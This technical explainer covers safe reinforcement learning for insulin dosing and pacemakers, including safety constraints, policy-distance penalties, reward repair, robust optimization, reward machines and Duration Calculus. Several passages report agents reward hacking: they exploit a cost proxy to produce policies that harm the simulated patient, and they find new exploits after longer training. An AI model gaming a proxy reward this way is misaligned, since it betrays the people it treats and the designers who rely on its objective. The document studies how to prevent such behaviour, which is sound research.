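Cost is an obviously incomplete measure of health, but *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2017) used a reward that penalised hypoglycaemia. The simulated patient had type 1 diabetes and an existing rule for how much insulin to inject before a meal. A learning algorithm had to propose a better rule using records of days under the existing one. Over 200 trials, a standard algorithm often returned a rule that made hypoglycaemia more common.

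A return adds good and bad effects together, so a large enough improvement in one can outweigh harm in another. Suppose each hour of low glucose subtracts 3 points and each hour of high glucose subtracts 1. A patient with one low hour and eight high hours a day scores −11. A new treatment rule changes this to two low hours and two high hours, which scores −8. An agent that maximizes the return would choose the new rule, even though it doubles the time spent with low glucose.

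A larger penalty for lows would reverse that choice, but it would not have been enough in these trials. The harmful rules already had lower true returns than the original rule, so ranking by true return would have placed them below it. But the algorithm had only estimates from a limited number of days, and comparing many candidates on little data tends to select one whose estimate is too high by luck. Averaging over trials then mixes patients whose treatment improved with those whose treatment got worse.

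Thomas and colleagues therefore took the safety requirement out of the reward and placed it on the algorithm. The user chooses a measure $h$ of how much hypoglycaemia occurs in a day. If $\theta_0$ is the existing rule and $\theta$ is the one the algorithm returns, the requirement is

$$\Pr\big(\mathbb{E}[h\mid\theta]-\mathbb{E}[h\mid\theta_0]\le 0\big)\ge 1-\delta$$

The probability refers to the data, so with δ = 0.05, if many similar patients each supplied their own records, the algorithm would return a rule that increases expected hypoglycaemia for at most 5% of them. It uses statistical tests to estimate the confidence warranted in a proposed rule, and keeps the existing rule when there is too little evidence. The standard algorithm always changed the rule, while the constrained one often kept it when data were scarce, began to improve it with three to six months of records, and did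 not increase hypoglycaemia in any trial.

The constraint still contains an average, $\mathbb{E}[h\mid\theta]$. If $h$ counts minutes below 70 mg/dL, a rule can replace several mild lows with one severe low and still satisfy the constraint. The user can guard against that by setting $h$ to 1 on any day with a severe low and 0 otherwise, although rare events take longer to show up in the data. The method also does not protect against a harm that the user did not think to measure.

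### Staying close to a known policy

Laidlaw and colleagues keep the faulty proxy but penalise the agent for moving away from the base policy. They prove that the gain in true reward cannot fall below a certain value:

$$\frac{J(\pi,R)-J(\pi_0,R)}{\sigma}\ \ge\ \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\frac{J(\pi,\tilde R)-J(\pi_0,\tilde R)}{\tilde\sigma}-\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

The first term in the large brackets is the gain in proxy reward. The second grows with $\chi^2$ (chi-squared), which measures how much more time the new policy spends in combinations of state and action that are rare under the base policy.

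Suppose ρ is 0.8, and the base policy spends 1% of its time with glucose above 300. If the new policy spends 10% of its time there and otherwise behaves as before, $\chi^2$ is 0.82 and the second term is 0.54. The proxy reward must then improve by more than 0.54 standard deviations before the formula guarantees any improvement in health. If the new policy spends 20% of its time there, the proxy reward must improve by more than 1.15 standard deviations. If the new policy reaches states that the base policy never reaches, the formula guarantees nothing.

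The right-hand side of the formula is hard to train on because $\chi^2$ cannot be calculated directly for a glucose simulator. The researchers instead train a second neural network to distinguish the new policy's steps from the base policy's, and estimate $\chi^2$ from its output. For comparison, they also tried the simpler penalty common in training language models, which measures only how differently the two policies act in the same state. Each figure in the table is the median of five training runs.

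| Training | Health score, thousands |
|---|---|
| Base policy | −72.6 |
| Cost alone | −599.0 |
| Cost, with doses close to the base policy's | −74.8 |
| Cost, with states and doses close to the base policy's | −47.6 |
| Health score itself | −43.4 |

Keeping doses close to the base policy's prevented the disaster but brought no improvement. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at every step chooses almost the same dose as the base policy in any given state, but after a day the patient's glucose is far from where the base policy would have left it. A penalty on differences in both states and doses accounts for this because it also compares glucose levels. With that penalty, an agent trained only on cost performed almost as well as one trained on health.

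That result is for the best of several penalty strengths, as judged by the true health score. No such score is available for a real patient, or the designer would have used it as the reward. The method also needs a reasonably good base policy, because staying near a poor existing treatment limits how much the agent can improve.

### Repairing the reward by comparing runs

A clinician who can't write down a complete reward may still recognise bad treatment. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, use such judgments to correct a proxy reward. They train an agent on the proxy and ask whether a run by this agent or one by a reference policy is better. They train a neural network on the answers to learn a correction, add it to the proxy, and repeat the process with a newly trained agent.

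A clinician's preference between two runs can justify different corrections to the proxy reward. Suppose a run on the reference policy costs $120 and a run on very little insulin costs $60, so the proxy rewards are −120 and −60, but the clinician prefers the reference run. The correction could add 70 points to the reference run or subtract 70 from the low-insulin run. Adding points would also reward any mistakes the reference policy makes. The training objective is therefore biased towards subtraction, and towards leaving the proxy unchanged where it already ranks two runs correctly. When the researchers removed these two biases, performance fell in every test environment, and the corrected reward began to favour poor actions that the reference policy had taken.

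In the insulin task, where the starting proxy was again cost, the repaired reward led to better health scores than every alternative the researchers tried, including the penalty of Laidlaw and colleagues and learning a reward from comparisons without a starting proxy. The agents also outperformed the reference policy. But when the researchers continued to train an insulin agent on the finished reward for longer than they had during the repairs, its performance eventually deteriorated. The repair had dealt with the exploits that earlier agents found, but this agent apparently found others with further training. Longer training did not cause a similar decline in the traffic and pandemic tasks.

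A program made the comparisons using the true health reward, with some random errors, and no clinician took part. Each simulated run had 5,760 steps, which is 20 days at one step every five minutes, so a human judge would have to repeatedly compare pairs of 20-day glucose records. The researchers prove that once the trained policy stops changing between rounds, it is at least as good as the reference policy. But the proof assumes error-free judgments on every pair of runs, which few clinics could supply.

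### Preparing for the worst correlated reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, note that many different true rewards could have the same correlation with a given proxy, and the designer does not know which is right. They train their agent against whichever of these rewards gives its current policy the lowest score.

They found a formula for that worst case, so the agent doesn't have to search for it. If the proxy reward has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the base policy, the agent maximises

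$$\rho\,J(\pi,\tilde R)-\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-J(\pi,\tilde R)^2}$$

This guarantee is slightly stronger than that of Laidlaw and colleagues. In the earlier example with 20% of time above 300 mg/dL, if the proxy improves by 1.5 standard deviations, the older formula guarantees that the true reward improves by 0.44 standard deviations, and the new one guarantees 0.49.

In the insulin task, with cost as the proxy, the method reached a health score of −48,200. The base policy, a network trained to imitate a conventional insulin controller, scored −79,700 in these runs, and the original penalty method scored −49,700. Giving the older method a better-trained network for estimating $\chi^2$ was enough to raise its score to −48,300, so the worst-case objective added almost nothing to the simulated patient's health beyond what better estimation achieved. It did improve the worst-case score,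 from −8.8 to −1.7. The base policy would score 0 on that scale, because every reward in the set gives it the same average. By the method's own measure, even its best insulin policy was therefore not guaranteed to improve on the base policy.

The designer also has to assume a value for ρ, and in the insulin task the choice mattered a great deal.

| Assumed correlation | Health score, thousands | Worst-case score |
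|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −169.3 | −318.0 |
| 0.3 | −118.3 | −139.5 |
| 0.5 | −125.1 | −126.4 |
| 0.6 | −95.9 | −84.7 |
| 0.7 | −51.7 | −18.8 |
| 0.8 | −33.3 | −11.3 |
| 0.9 | −48.2 | −1.7 |

With every value from 0.1 to 0.6, the agent treated the patient worse than the base policy did, even though a low value means less trust in the proxy and so seems cautious. An agent that distrusts the proxy this much could, in principle, keep to the base policy and score 0. The agent's much worse results suggest a failure of training or estimation as well as excessive caution.

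Liu and colleagues chose 0.9 as the assumed correlation between the proxy and the true reward because it gave the best worst-case score, which can be calculated without knowing the true reward. But they calculated each worst case at the correlation assumed in training. A higher correlation leaves fewer rewards in the set, so the worst case is usually milder. Choosing by worst-case score therefore tends to favour trusting the proxy, and here it led them to choose 0.9 over 0.8, which gave a considerably better health score. They suggest instead estimating the correlation from a sample of steps for which someone can supply the true reward.

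### Learning from imagined patients

All these repairs, except the constraint on hypoglycaemia, require the agent to run its treatments in a simulator, including the harmful ones. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026) write rewards without such runs by asking for judgments about hypothetical patients. One language model plays a stakeholder and another a facilitator, and together they choose a small set of measurable features. In an insulin task, these might be hours below 70 mg/dL and total insulin used. The method then makes up runs by picking a total for each feature from a plausible range, and asks which of two runs is better. The two runs differ in at most two features, to make the comparison easier. The method uses the answers to learn each feature's weight in the reward.

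The researchers tested learned rewards by comparing how they and the true reward ranked 500 simulated runs. A score of 1 means the rankings match, 0 means they are unrelated and −1 means they are reversed. When the goal was to minimise health risk, insulin rewards that a language model wrote directly scored 0.16 without a description of the goal, 0.27 with a realistic description and 0.21 with a very detailed one. A score of 0.21 means the reward ranks about 60% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. The new method, which has a language model judge imagined runs, scored 0.85 and 0.84 with the same two descriptions, ranking about 92% of pairs correctly.

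The language model did better at writing rewards directly when the goal combined treatment cost with the risk of death. Its insulin rewards scored 0.79 with the realistic description and 0.84 with the detailed one, compared with 0.89 and 0.95 for the new method. A designer who had tried only that goal might have concluded that direct prompting works.

These scores don't show whether the rewards are safe to train on. The researchers did not train any agents on them, partly because training is slow. They took the 500 test runs from agents at various stages of training on the true reward. An agent trained on a learned reward may try treatments that appear in none of those runs. A high score is therefore much like the high correlation that the cost reward had under a base policy before an agent exploited it.

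### Hazards in sepsis treatment

Safety engineers usually start by listing possible harms, then ask how the system could cause each one. Researchers have applied this approach to the AI Clinician, which Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues introduced in 2018. The AI Clinician recommends doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for intensive care patients with sepsis. It learned from hospital records, with the usual reward for survival given at the end of the stay.

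*Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) defines four hazards in sepsis treatment. The team included researchers from the University of York and the AI Clinician's developers. For three of the hazards, the original AI Clinician recommended fewer hazardous decisions on patient records than clinicians had made. The difference for the fourth was not statistically significant. The team then changed the reward to reflect the safety constraints and trained a new agent, which made safer recommendations with no loss in estimated performance. The comparison with clinicians is less certain than the comparison between the two agents, because the records may not contain the clinicians' reasons for some apparently hazardous decisions.

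In an earlier York analysis, *Safety-driven design of machine learning for sepsis treatment* (2021), Jia, Lawton and colleagues concentrated on sudden changes in the vasopressor dose. Clinicians normally change the dose gradually, because an abrupt change can make blood pressure dangerously high or low. A high dose may be right for a patient who has been receiving nearly as much for hours, but dangerous for one who was receiving none. To penalise abrupt changes, the reward function needs the previous dose as well as the new one.

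## A state machine that remembers what the reward depends on

To penalise a sudden change in a vasopressor dose, a reward function needs only one fact from the past, and the designer can add that fact to the state. A pacemaker's timing rules reach further back. Suppose a simplified device must pace exactly 6 ticks after the last heartbeat, and the patient's heart is silent. At every tick the device senses nothing, and it either paces or waits. A reward function that uses only the current tick can therefore return just two numbers, $x$ for pacing and $y$ for waiting. A controller that paces $n$ times in 12 ticks earns

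$$nx+(12-n)y$$

This total depends on how many pulses the controller sends, but not on when it sends them. Pacing at ticks 6 and 12, which is correct, earns the same as pacing at ticks 1 and 2 and then stopping. Changing $x$ and $y$ doesn't help, because the agent does best by pacing at every tick if $x$ is larger and by never pacing if $y$ is larger. The reward for a pulse has to be low at tick 3 and high at tick 6.

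### The parts of a reward machine

A reward machine makes the reward depend on a small amount of stored history. *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2018) introduced the idea. In the paper's main example, an agent moves around a grid of offices and earns 1 for reaching a particular office only if it has already picked up coffee and has not stepped on any decorations. The agent's position doesn't show whether it has the coffee, so the machine has one state for "no coffee yet" and another for "has coffee".

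Their main aim was faster learning. They argue that since somebody has to program the reward function anyway, there is little reason to hide its structure from the agent. They also mention that the machines can express safety constraints, and other researchers have since used them for this. For example, *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (Yan, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward machine to build traffic regulations into the reward of a simulated driver.

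Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, give a tidier definition. A simple reward machine consists of:

- a finite set of states $U$, including a starting state $u_0$
- a set of terminal states $F$, which end the run (the set is empty if the task never ends)
- a set of labels, which are true-or-false statements about the current step
- a transition function $\delta_u$, which gives the next state
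- a reward function $\delta_r$, which gives a number.

If $\sigma_t$ is the set of labels that are true at step $t$, the machine does two things at that step:

$$u_{t+1}=\delta_u(u_t,\sigma_t),\qquad r_t=\delta_r(u_t,\sigma_t)$$

A separate *labelling function* connects the machine to the environment. It takes the environment's state before the step, the agent's action and the state afterwards, and returns the labels that are true. The machine receives only these labels, such as "glucose is below 70", and never the raw glucose reading or voltage.

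In the general version, each machine state supplies a reward function instead of a number. The designer of an insulin controller could then score glucose by one formula on an ordinary day and by a stricter one for some hours after a low. Any reward that depends only on the current step is a reward machine with a single state, so every hand-written formula for a single glucose reading already fits the definition.

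### A pacemaker that waits six ticks

The smallest VVI pacemaker that Komp trained had an interval of 6 ticks and a refractory period of 2 ticks. At a lower rate limit of 60 beats a minute, each tick lasts about 167 ms. A simplified machine for those timings needs two labels. At each tick, *sensed* is true if the device detects a signal from the ventricle, and *paced* is true if it sends a pulse.

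The machine's state is the number of the next tick, counting from the last beat. It starts in state 1, just after a beat, and a pulse is due in state 6. A seventh state, V, stands for a violation. Moves with no number beside them in the table earn a reward of 0.

| State | Neither label true | Sensed, not paced | Paced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | to 2 | to 2 | to V, −1 |
| 2 | to 3 | to 3 | to V, −1 |
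| 3 | to 4 | to 1 | to V, −1 |
| 4 | to 5 | to 1 | to V, −1 |
| 5 | to 6 | to 1 | to V, −1 |
| 6 | to V, −1 | to 1 | to 1, +1 |
| V | stay in V | stay in V | stay in V |

In states 1 and 2, a sensed signal has no effect because the device is still in its refractory period. From state 3 onwards, a sensed signal counts as a beat and restarts the count. V is *absorbing*, meaning that the machine never leaves it and gives no further reward. The 2018 reward machine for the coffee task has a state like this for a broken decoration, while the 2020 version ends the run instead, which gives the same return.

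To fill in the table, the designer has to decide cases the written rule leaves open. For example, the heart might beat on its own at tick 6, just as the device paces. In this table, that counts as an on-time pulse, because the device had to choose its action before it could sense the beat.

Three controllers each run for 12 ticks on a silent heart. One paces at ticks 6 and 12, one never paces, and one paces every 3 ticks.

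| Controller | Machine's state at ticks 1 to 12 | Rewards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 2 3 4 5 6 1 2 3 4 5 6 | +1 at tick 6, +1 at tick 12 | +2 |
| Never paces | 1 2 3 4 5 6 V V V V V V | −1 at tick 6 | −1 |
| Paces every 3 ticks | 1 2 3 V V V V V V V V V | −1 at tick 3 | −1 |

The correct controller scores highest, which no reward based only on the current tick could guarantee. The tie between the other two is less satisfactory, because one leaves the patient without a heartbeat and the other makes the heart beat at 120 a minute, which most people would survive for a while. Discounting makes this worse. With γ = 0.9 per tick, the penalty at tick 3 is worth −0.81 and the one at tick 6 only −0.59, so never pacing would score higher than pacing too fast.

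The absorbing state also gives the agent no reason to recover from a mistake, although a real patient would still need the next pulse. A designer could instead keep the machine in state 6 when a pulse is late, subtract 1 for every tick without a beat, and let a late pulse return the machine to state 1 without a reward. The controller that never paces would then score −7 over the same 12 ticks, and the correct one would still score +2.

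### One sensed beat

Suppose the heart produces one beat of its own, at tick 4. The machine is in state 4 and *sensed* is true, so it goes back to state 1. The next pulse is now due at tick 10. A controller that follows the rule paces then and earns +1, which is its total for the 12 ticks. A controller on a fixed schedule still paces at tick 6, when the machine is in state 2, so the pulse earns −1. The two controllers were indistinguishable on the silent heart, so training on a heart that never beats would not teach an agent to respond to beats.

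If the signal comes at tick 2 instead, the machine moves from state 2 to state 3, as it would with no signal. Pulses are still due at ticks 6 and 12, and the total is +2. The signal may be identical in both runs, and only the machine's state determines whether it counts as a beat.

The correct controller earns less when the heart produces a natural beat, +1 instead of +2, although its treatment is equally good. This does no harm here because every early pulse is a violation, so the agent has no permitted way to earn more by pacing ahead of a natural beat.

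The move from state 6 to state 1 earns +1 after a pulse and 0 after a natural beat, which some definitions of a reward machine don't allow. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition in which the reward depends only on the state the machine leaves and the state it enters, so both cases would have to earn the same reward. The designer can get around this by splitting state 1 in two, one for "just paced" and one for "just beat naturally". The definition also includes an accepting state for success and a rejecting state for failure that cannot be undone. V would be the rejecting state, but a pacemaker has no obvious accepting state because its task never finishes.

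### The product state

Even when the reward is correct, the agent needs to be able to tell when it will receive it. Suppose the agent sees only that the device has sensed nothing. The −1 for pacing at tick 3 and the +1 for pacing at tick 6 then both adjust the same estimate, the value of pacing when nothing has been sensed. McCallum describes the general problem that an agent whose state contains only what it currently perceives will choose wrongly when two situations look alike but require different actions.

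Letting the agent see the machine's state as well solves this problem. The *product state* $\langle s,u\rangle$ pairs the environment's state $s$ with the machine's state $u$. The agent now estimates the value of pacing during silence separately for each machine state, so it can learn that a pulse is bad in ⟨silent, 3⟩ and good in ⟨silent, 6⟩.

The product is itself a Markov decision process. While the run continues, its transition probabilities are

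$$P'(\langle s',u'\rangle\mid\langle s,u\rangle,a)=\begin{cases}P(s'\mid s,a)&\text{if }u'=\delta_u(u,L(s,a,s'))\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $L$ is the labelling function. The environment moves with its usual probabilities, and once it has moved, the labels determine the machine's next state exactly. The reward depends only on $u$ and the labels, which come from $s$, $a$ and $s'$. Nothing earlier matters, so the reward is Markov again. As Toro Icarte and colleagues point out, any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can therefore train on the product, and its guarantees still hold there.

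The device also has to keep updating the machine's state after training. It can ignore the rewards, but the policy still takes $u$ as an input. A pacemaker that ran the trained policy without counting ticks would again detect only silence.

Pairing the machine's state with the environment state $s$ lets the reward depend on past events, but it doesn't supply everything missing from $s$. A machine that counts consecutive low glucose readings doesn't track the insulin still acting under the skin, so the designer has to include that in $s$.

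### Adding timers instead

For the 6-tick rule, the reward machine offers nothing new. States 1 to 6 are a timer with instructions for when to reset it, and a timer in the environment's state would also make the reward Markov.

*About Time* (Roy, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) defines *timed reward machines*, which have clocks as well as states. A transition can require a clock to have a certain value, and can reset it. The pacemaker example then needs only two states, "running" and "violated", and one clock. A pulse when the clock reaches 6 earns +1 and resets the clock, while a sensed signal resets the clock only after tick 2. If time moves in whole ticks, the clock's value becomes part of the product state, as the sceptic proposes.

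Clocks make the rule shorter to write, but the agent still has to distinguish the same situations. In one test by Roy and colleagues, combining a simulated taxi's 500 environment states with a six-state machine and its clocks produced 51,000 states, or 17 clock settings for each pair of environment and machine states. The agent encountered only 1,050 of the 51,000 during training, because most combinations could never arise.

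Their agent also chooses how long to wait before its next action, and the environment's state does not change while it waits. This assumption works for a parked taxi, but a heart may beat during the wait. The pacemaker agent avoids this problem by choosing an action at every tick.

An ordinary reward machine has to give each tick its own state. The tool that Komp used to build his machines did this automatically, so he could not change the pacing rate once a machine was finished. That ruled out *rate response*, in which the device paces faster when the patient is active. The number of states in the product also grew quickly, from 120 with an interval of 6 ticks and a refractory period of 2 to 4,360 with an interval of 16 and a refractory period of 6.

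Given these costs, the main reason to use the machine is that people can see and check what it stores. In ordinary reward code, a timer is a counter and several lines that reset it, which may be far apart. If a programmer forgets the refractory period and resets the counter at every sensed signal, a stray signal at tick 2 postpones the pulse from tick 6 to tick 8, and the agent learns to leave gaps of 1,333 ms between beats. In the table, the same mistake would be a "to 1" instead of a "to 3" in the row for state 2. The seven states and four combinations of labels give 28 cases, so a person or a program can check every one.

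The machine also stores only what the rule uses. After a long silence, a general-purpose timer would keep counting to 7, 8 and 9, although the violation has already happened and later numbers don't change the reward. Roy and colleagues apply the same principle to clocks by treating all values above the largest number in the rules as equivalent. The machine's states can also hold the other facts that DDD pacing depends on, such as whether an atrial beat came first, so the designer doesn't need a separate mechanism for each.

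### Rules that need too much memory

A reward machine has finitely many states, so it can count to 6 by using a state for each number, but it cannot count without limit. Formally, it can distinguish only histories that *regular expressions*, a standard notation for patterns in sequences, can describe. For example, it could not base a reward on whether a pacemaker has sent more pulses than it has sensed beats over an unlimited lifetime.

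Most treatment rules have a fixed time window, so this limit rarely matters in principle, but a machine can still need too many states to be practical. A rule that allows at most six low glucose readings in a row needs eight states, one for each count from 0 to 6 and one for a violation. A cap on total insulin in any four hours is much harder to track, because the machine has to record when each dose will drop out of the window.

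With one dose an hour and a choice of 0, 2 or 5 units, the machine must store the last three doses. There are 27 combinations, which is manageable. With a dose every five minutes, it must store the last 47 doses, and there are about $2.7\times10^{22}$ combinations, too many for anyone to write out or check in a table.

Here the sceptic's approach is better. The designer can store the recent doses in the environment's state, calculate the four-hour total there, and give the machine a single label, "the total is above the cap". This doesn't make the product smaller, but a neural network can take the doses as ordinary numerical inputs, and the part people have to read stays short.

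### What the machine leaves to the designer

As Komp explains, a reward machine for a pacemaker contains the rules for when the device must pace, not the controller itself. If those rules are wrong, as in the 6-tick table, the machine will consistently reward the wrong treatment.

Suppose the heart produces no beats, but the device picks up electrical interference at every second tick. The signal at tick 2 falls in the refractory period and has no effect. The signal at tick 4 counts as a beat and returns the machine to state 1. This repeats every four ticks, so the machine never reaches state 6. A controller that never paces scores 0, the best possible total, even though the patient has no heartbeat. A controller that sends the pulse the patient needs at tick 6 scores −1. The labels are accurate, since *sensed* means only that the device picked up a signal.

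Komp's full requirements prevent this, because a signal in the refractory period restarts that period but not the main interval. The signal at tick 2 makes ticks 3 and 4 refractory, the one at tick 4 does the same for ticks 5 and 6, and the pulse is still due at tick 6. The machine now has to track both the ticks since the last beat and the ticks left in the refractory period. Giving each possible pair of counts its own state takes 16 states, including V, instead of 7. The correct controller then scores +2 despite the interference, and the one that never paces scores −1. The designer has to know about interference to write this version and wouldn't learn about it from the definition of a reward machine, which is one reason to start from written safety requirements.

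The labels must also be correct. If the device misses a real beat at tick 4, the machine continues to state 6 and rewards a pulse only two ticks after that beat. Parac and colleagues note that most methods for learning reward machines assume perfect labels, which real sensors do not provide.

The designer also chooses the reward values. Suppose someone wants to save the battery and changes the original table to subtract 2 points for every pulse. Over 12 ticks on a silent heart, the correct controller now scores −2. The controller that never paces still scores −1, because the machine subtracts a point once and then stays in V. The insulin rewards that favoured an early collapse had the same fault, and the machine's memory of the last beat does not prevent it. The version that subtracts 1 for every late tick would still favour the correct controller, which would score −2 while the controller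 that never paces would score −7.

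## Turning written safety requirements into a reward machine

The 6-tick table rewarded the wrong treatment under electrical interference because it lacked a rule about the refractory period. Pacemaker engineers have already written that rule down. Komp and his co-authors therefore started from a manufacturer's document, rewrote its requirements as logical formulas, and used software to turn the formulas into a reward machine.

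### The manufacturer's document

Boston Scientific's *PACEMAKER System Specification* (2007) describes an earlier dual-chamber pacemaker in ordinary English. A requirement is any sentence containing the word "shall", or any item in a list. The company released the document so that researchers could test mathematical methods for checking software on a realistic device. Dole, Gupta and colleagues explain in *Correct-by-Construction Reinforcement Learning of Cardiac Pacemakers from Duration Calculus Requirements* (2023) that the company first removed references to its proprietary algorithms. On the first page, the company disclaims the document's safety, efficacy and fitness for purpose, so a device could meet every requirement and still be unsafe to implant.

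Many groups have since written these requirements in formal languages. Gomes and Oliveira used Z, a specification language with no built-in way to express real time, and Komp points out that they left out the refractory periods. In 2012, Jiang and colleagues built the pacemaker directly from five *timed automata*, which are finite-state machines with clocks, without first writing the requirements in logic. One automaton enforced the lower rate, one the upper rate and one the delay from atrium to ventricle, and two handled refractory periods. They tested the pacemaker against a simulated heart using a model checker, a program that explores every state a system can reach.

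That heart model could beat at almost any time, and Chen, Diciolla and colleagues objected in *Quantitative Verification of Implantable Cardiac Pacemakers* that its rhythms were too irregular to be realistic. They replaced it with a model that generates lifelike electrocardiograms in 2 ms steps, so five minutes of heart activity took 150,000 states. Komp considers the 2012 model the most complete of the earlier efforts. Dole and colleagues say its drawback is that somebody has to translate the English requirements into automata by hand, and that the result is hard to interpret.

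### Formulas about stretches of time

Komp and his co-authors chose Duration Calculus, a logic that Zhou Chaochen, Tony Hoare and Anders Ravn introduced in 1991. Its formulas are true or false of an interval of time, whereas most logics for computer systems describe what is true at a moment. This makes it suitable for rules about waiting times.

As an invented example, suppose a patient's glucose is low from minute 20 to 35 and from minute 100 to 120 of a four-hour interval, and the patient takes two doses of insulin.

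| Notation | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| $\ell$ | Length of the interval | 240 minutes |
| $\int low$ | Total time for which glucose is low | 35 minutes |
| $\Sigma\, dose$ | Number of doses | 2 |
| $\lceil low\rceil$ | Glucose is low throughout | False for the four hours, true for minutes 20 to 35 |
| $\lceil low\rceil^{\bullet}$ | Glucose is low at a single instant | True at minute 25 |
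| $D_1\frown D_2$ | The interval can be cut in two so that $D_1$ holds for the first part and $D_2$ for the second | $\lceil low\rceil\frown\lceil\neg low\rceil$ is true for minutes 20 to 100, with the cut at 35 |

The last operator is called *chop*. It also provides a way to talk about everything inside an interval. The formula $true\frown D\frown true$ means that $D$ holds for some piece of the interval, because $true$ holds for whatever is left on either side. $\Box D$ means that no piece breaks $D$, so $D$ holds for every interval inside the larger one. A limit of 30 low minutes in any four hours is then

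$$\Box\big[(\ell=240)\rightarrow(\textstyle\int low\le 30)\big]$$

In 2021, Dole, Gupta and colleagues, in *Event-Triggered and Time-Triggered Duration Calculus for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, gave a similar rule for the heart, where $hb$ is true at each heartbeat and time is in seconds:

$$\Box\big[(\ell=60)\rightarrow(60\le\Sigma\,hb\le 100)\big]$$

In words, every 60-second stretch of time contains at least 60 and at most 100 heartbeats. The 60 seconds may start at any instant, so a slow half-minute is detected even if it falls across two clock minutes.

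The rule is still weaker than it looks. Suppose a heart beats at 84 a minute for 50 seconds, stops for 10 seconds, and repeats this. Every 60-second stretch contains about 70 beats, so the heart satisfies the rule, although a 10-second pause is long enough to make a person faint. Another formula excludes the pause:

$$\Box\big[\lceil\neg hb\rceil\rightarrow(\ell\le 1)\big]$$

The heart must never go more than one second without a beat. The heart-rate rule is also sometimes too strict, since a healthy heart often beats fewer than 60 times a minute during sleep and more than 100 during exercise.

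### One pacing rule

Komp wrote his VVI specification by hand as four main formulas and four abbreviations used inside them. One English requirement may be spread over several formulas, so he lists the requirements behind each formula. The list covers 11 of the 14 VVI requirements, and the model omits blanking, the short period in which the device ignores every signal.

One of the main formulas covers what happens after a pace. In slightly simplified notation, with $VP$ for a ventricular pace, it is

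$$\Box\big[\big((\lceil VP\rceil^{\bullet}\frown true)\wedge onlyref\big)\rightarrow\big((\ell=pace)\frown\lceil VP\rceil^{\bullet}\big)\big]$$

Here $pace$ is the lower rate interval. $onlyref$ means that the interval has length $pace$ and any signals sensed in it came during a refractory period. The formula means that whenever a stretch of time begins with a ventricular pace, lasts one lower rate interval and contains no signals sensed outside a refractory period, it ends with another ventricular pace.

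Suppose the interval is 6 ticks and the pacemaker paces the heart at tick 0. If the heart produces no beat of its own during the interval, the formula requires another pace at tick 6. If the heart beats on its own at tick 4, $onlyref$ is false and this formula requires nothing. Another formula then starts a new interval from tick 4.

### Why not a simpler logic?

The best-known logic for requirements of this kind is *linear temporal logic* (LTL). Its main operators are "next", "until", "eventually" and "always", so it can express the order of events. An LTL formula can require that a pace eventually follows every atrial beat, but a device that waits an hour before pacing would satisfy it. If time is divided into ticks, a formula can count them by repeating "next", but this is impractical for 1,000 ticks, though manageable for 6. Metric temporal logic and signal temporal logic attach time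 limits to the operators. Komp objects that both lack a good way to count events in a window or to add up how long a condition held.

Dole and colleagues also argue that Duration Calculus can be exponentially shorter than LTL. Their example is the requirement that three events each happen exactly once, which they say LTL can express only by listing every order in which the events could occur. LTL doesn't need that list. It can express "it does not happen until some moment, happens then, and never happens again" for each event, and join the three statements with "and". The heart-rate rule supports their argument better, because LTL has no symbol for a count, so whoever writes the rule would have to build one up tick by tick.

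### When no program can decide

This expressiveness makes the full logic *undecidable*, as Zhou Chaochen, Michael Hansen and Peter Sestoft proved in 1993. No program can determine, for every formula, whether some trace satisfies it, so a designer might never learn that two safety requirements contradict each other.

The proof uses a computer with two counters, which can add 1 to a counter, subtract 1, or check whether it is zero. This computer can run any program, and no general method can predict whether a program will ever stop. Duration Calculus can describe a run of this computer, for example by giving each step one unit of time and representing a counter's value by the number of marks within that unit. Time is continuous, so any number of marks will fit. A formula can require each mark to have a copy exactly one unit later, except for the mark that the step adds or removes. Some trace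 satisfies the whole description only if the computer eventually stops, so a program that could decide whether such formulas can be satisfied could also predict whether any program will stop, which is impossible.

The trick depends on starting a new measurement at every mark while earlier ones are still running. In 2021, Dole and colleagues defined two restricted versions of the logic that prevent this overlap.

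In the *event-triggered* version, a formula can measure time only from the most recent occurrence of a named event. Each new occurrence restarts the measurement, so one clock for each kind of event is enough. This version suits pacemaker rules well because most of their waiting times run from the last beat or pace.

In the *time-triggered* version, a formula's measurements can start only at whole ticks of a shared clock, not at marks between them. The pacing rule above comes from a specification written in this version.

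Dole and colleagues also had to drop $\int P$ from both versions to make every formula decidable. Adding up separate periods requires a clock that can pause, and automata with such clocks are undecidable even when events control them. Losing $\int P$ is less of a problem for glucose, because sensors report at fixed intervals. With a reading every five minutes, a designer can replace "at most 30 low minutes" with "at most six low readings" and use $\Sigma$. But the heart-rate rule doesn't fit the event-triggered version, because its 60 seconds may begin at any instant.

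Two years later, Dole and colleagues took another approach for the dual-chamber device, keeping $\int P$ but limiting the length of the trace. They argue that formulas about a bounded number of events are enough, because the heart and pacemaker work in cycles and each atrial beat restarts the timing obligations. An automaton for a trace of at most $n$ events needs no loops, so it has a finite number of paths. Each path gives a list of simple inequalities about the times between events, such as $x_1\ge 350$ and $x_1+x_2\le 1000$. A program can check whether at least one list has a solution. The problem is NP-complete, so the check may be slow, but it always finishes.

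### The upper rate limit, step by step

Komp illustrates the event-triggered translation with an upper rate limit of 130 beats a minute, which means that two ventricular paces must be at least 462 ms apart. The translation has three steps:

1. Remove the time measurement from the formula and put a marker, $E$, in its place. What remains is a rule about order: after a pace and a period without one, the next pace must come with $E$.
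2. Build an ordinary finite-state automaton for that rule. It knows that a pace has happened and that the device has since stopped pacing, but has no idea how long ago that was.
3. Add a clock, $x$. Every pace resets it to zero, and every transition that includes $E$ now also requires $x\ge 462$.

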